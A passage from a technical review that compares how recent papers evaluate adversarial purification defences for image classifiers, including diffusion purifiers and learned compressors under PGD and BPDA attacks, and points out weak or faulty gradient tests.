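
The purifier estimates this average from four noise samples at each of 232 noise levels. At each level, it takes a small step that increases $R$, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original point to reduce $R$. This favours broad regions of low $R$ over narrow dips, which may result from errors in the denoiser. The final image must stay within a chosen L2 distance of the input, called the purification radius. Hoang and colleagues also trained the classifier on purified images.

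| Purification radius | No attack | PGD on bare classifier | BPDA through purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The setting that looks best in the grey-box test is the worst when the attacker targets the whole system, as was also true of DiffPure's noise level. These figures are for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 20 attack steps. Hoang and colleagues then ran 200 steps on 1,000 images under all three norms, with a radius of 3. For comparison, they list results from *ADBM* for DiffPure and for a modified version of DiffPure introduced in that paper.

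| Purifier | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurSAMERE, fixed random numbers | 84.6% | 67.9% | 66.9% | 63.9% |
| *ADBM*'s purifier | 91.9% | 47.7% | 53.5% | 63.3% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |

PurSAMERE's accuracy varies little between norms, so its protection does not seem limited to one kind of perturbation. But the comparison with the other purifiers may be unfair. Hoang and colleagues attacked their own purifier with BPDA, using the identity function as the substitute. They label the other two tests BPDA as well, but *ADBM* describes an attack with exact gradients. The choice of attack can greatly change the measured accuracy. In Collaert and colleagues' tests, DiffPure's average accuracy was 71.7% under BPDA and 40.6% under DiffHammer.

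Hoang and colleagues say that a test with fixed random numbers gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy. Fixing the random numbers removes one source of error, but the measured accuracy is still an upper bound on robustness, because BPDA can miss adversarial images. Increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 200 barely changed the L-infinity result, but extra steps help little if the gradient points the wrong way.

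An attacker who knows the random numbers also has more information than a normal white-box test provides. In Liu and colleagues' tests of this kind, as quoted by Hoang and colleagues, DiffPure's accuracy was 16.8%, or 5.0% with a denoising method that adds no fresh noise. These results show how much DiffPure relies on unpredictable choices, but they do not measure its accuracy when it draws new random numbers for each image.

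### When the purifier's gradients are useless

A purifier can also resist gradient attacks without any randomness. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested learned image compressors, in which neural networks encode an image compactly and then rebuild it. They placed the compressors in front of an ImageNet classifier and attacked it with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, taking ten steps. One compressor, Hyperprior, gave these results:

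| Attack on Hyperprior | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| Bare classifier's gradients, ignoring the compressor | 48.8% |
| Hyperprior's own gradients | 78.8% |
| BPDA with the identity function | 10.9% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate Hyperprior | 1.0% |

An attacker with full access to Hyperprior did not reduce accuracy, while one who ignored it cut accuracy by 30 points. The better-informed attacker could always run the simpler attack, so it can do worse only if the gradients are faulty. Räber and colleagues confirmed the problem by replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers. After 400 steps, accuracy was 79.2% with random numbers and 78.9% with the real gradients.

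Other compressors resisted attacks better. CRDR has a setting that makes the rebuilt image look more realistic by inventing plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves. Räber and colleagues argue that this realism makes CRDR harder to attack, and they found that CRDR's own gradients worked about as well for attacks as any substitute. But the results depended heavily on the number of steps.

| PGD steps, budget 4/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
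|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

High realism keeps its advantage after 400 attack steps, both in absolute accuracy and as a share of the accuracy without an attack. However, Räber and colleagues compare CRDR with adversarially trained classifiers and diffusion purifiers at only ten steps. In that comparison, CRDR has 35.9% accuracy on the full test set, and one adversarially trained classifier has 33.2%. With 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy falls well below 33.2%, although the adversarially trained classifier might also lose some accuracy. When Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 classifiers that were already robust, accuracy under attack fell in every case.

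They chose compressors partly because diffusion purifiers are slow to test. Lee and Kim's purifier took over an hour to process 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. An attack with ten steps and ten random runs per step would take at least 100 hours for those 100 images. These running times explain why many tests of diffusion purifiers use only a few hundred images and few steps.

### What recent papers use as their main test

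*MANI-Pure*, from September 2025, presents a diffusion purifier that adds more noise where it predicts perturbations. As is common, the paper tests it with PGD plus EOT, AutoAttack, and BPDA plus EOT, under L-infinity and L2 limits. The tests average each gradient over ten random runs and use ten steps for PGD and BPDA.

*MANI-Pure* also reports results for DiffPure, with a large CLIP network as the classifier. DiffPure's accuracy is 86.5% without an attack and 85.6% under PGD with EOT at 8/255, whereas Kassis and colleagues measured 48.1% with the same number of steps. The classifiers differ, but a loss of less than one point suggests that the gradients in the *MANI-Pure* test were faulty, which would make the test weak even though the attack is a strong one. MANI-Pure's own accuracy is 91.0% under PGD and 88.7% under BPDA, so BPDA's approximate gradient worked better for the attack than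 the gradient that was meant to be exact.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that blurs the image and then sharpens it with a diffusion model. In tests on images attacked with AutoAttack, rounding the colour values to whole numbers was enough alone to restore accuracy to 38.25%, and blurring raised it to 55.85%. More than two thirds of the accuracy after blurring could therefore come from rounding, which any saved image undergoes.

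In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) study purifiers for AI agents that read web pages and photographs. Their grey-box tests include PGD and attacks designed to survive compression and resizing, and they also run an attack through the purifier. Even without an attack, accuracy depended on how the system combined its random runs. On questions about text in photographs, one purifier lowered accuracy by 10.8 percentage points when the system averaged the scores from four runs, but by 4.0 points when it took a vote over 20 runs.

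| Paper | Attacks in the main tests | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| *MANI-Pure* | PGD, AutoAttack, BPDA | L-infinity, L2 |
| Collaert and colleagues | PGD, Carlini-Wagner, BPDA, DiffHammer | L-infinity, L2 |
| Räber and colleagues | PGD with exact and substitute gradients | L-infinity |
| Dai and colleagues | AutoAttack | L-infinity |
| Hoang and colleagues | PGD, mostly with BPDA | L-infinity, L1, L2 |
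| Lin and colleagues | PGD, APGD, compression-resistant attacks, an attack through the purifier | L-infinity |

Of these papers, only *FlowPure* uses Carlini-Wagner as a main test, and only against the classifier without the purifier. Hoang and colleagues mention that an attacker could combine Carlini-Wagner with BPDA, but they chose PGD because they expected other strong iterative attacks to give similar results. Theirs is the only paper in the table with an L1 test, which uses PGD instead of SLIDE.
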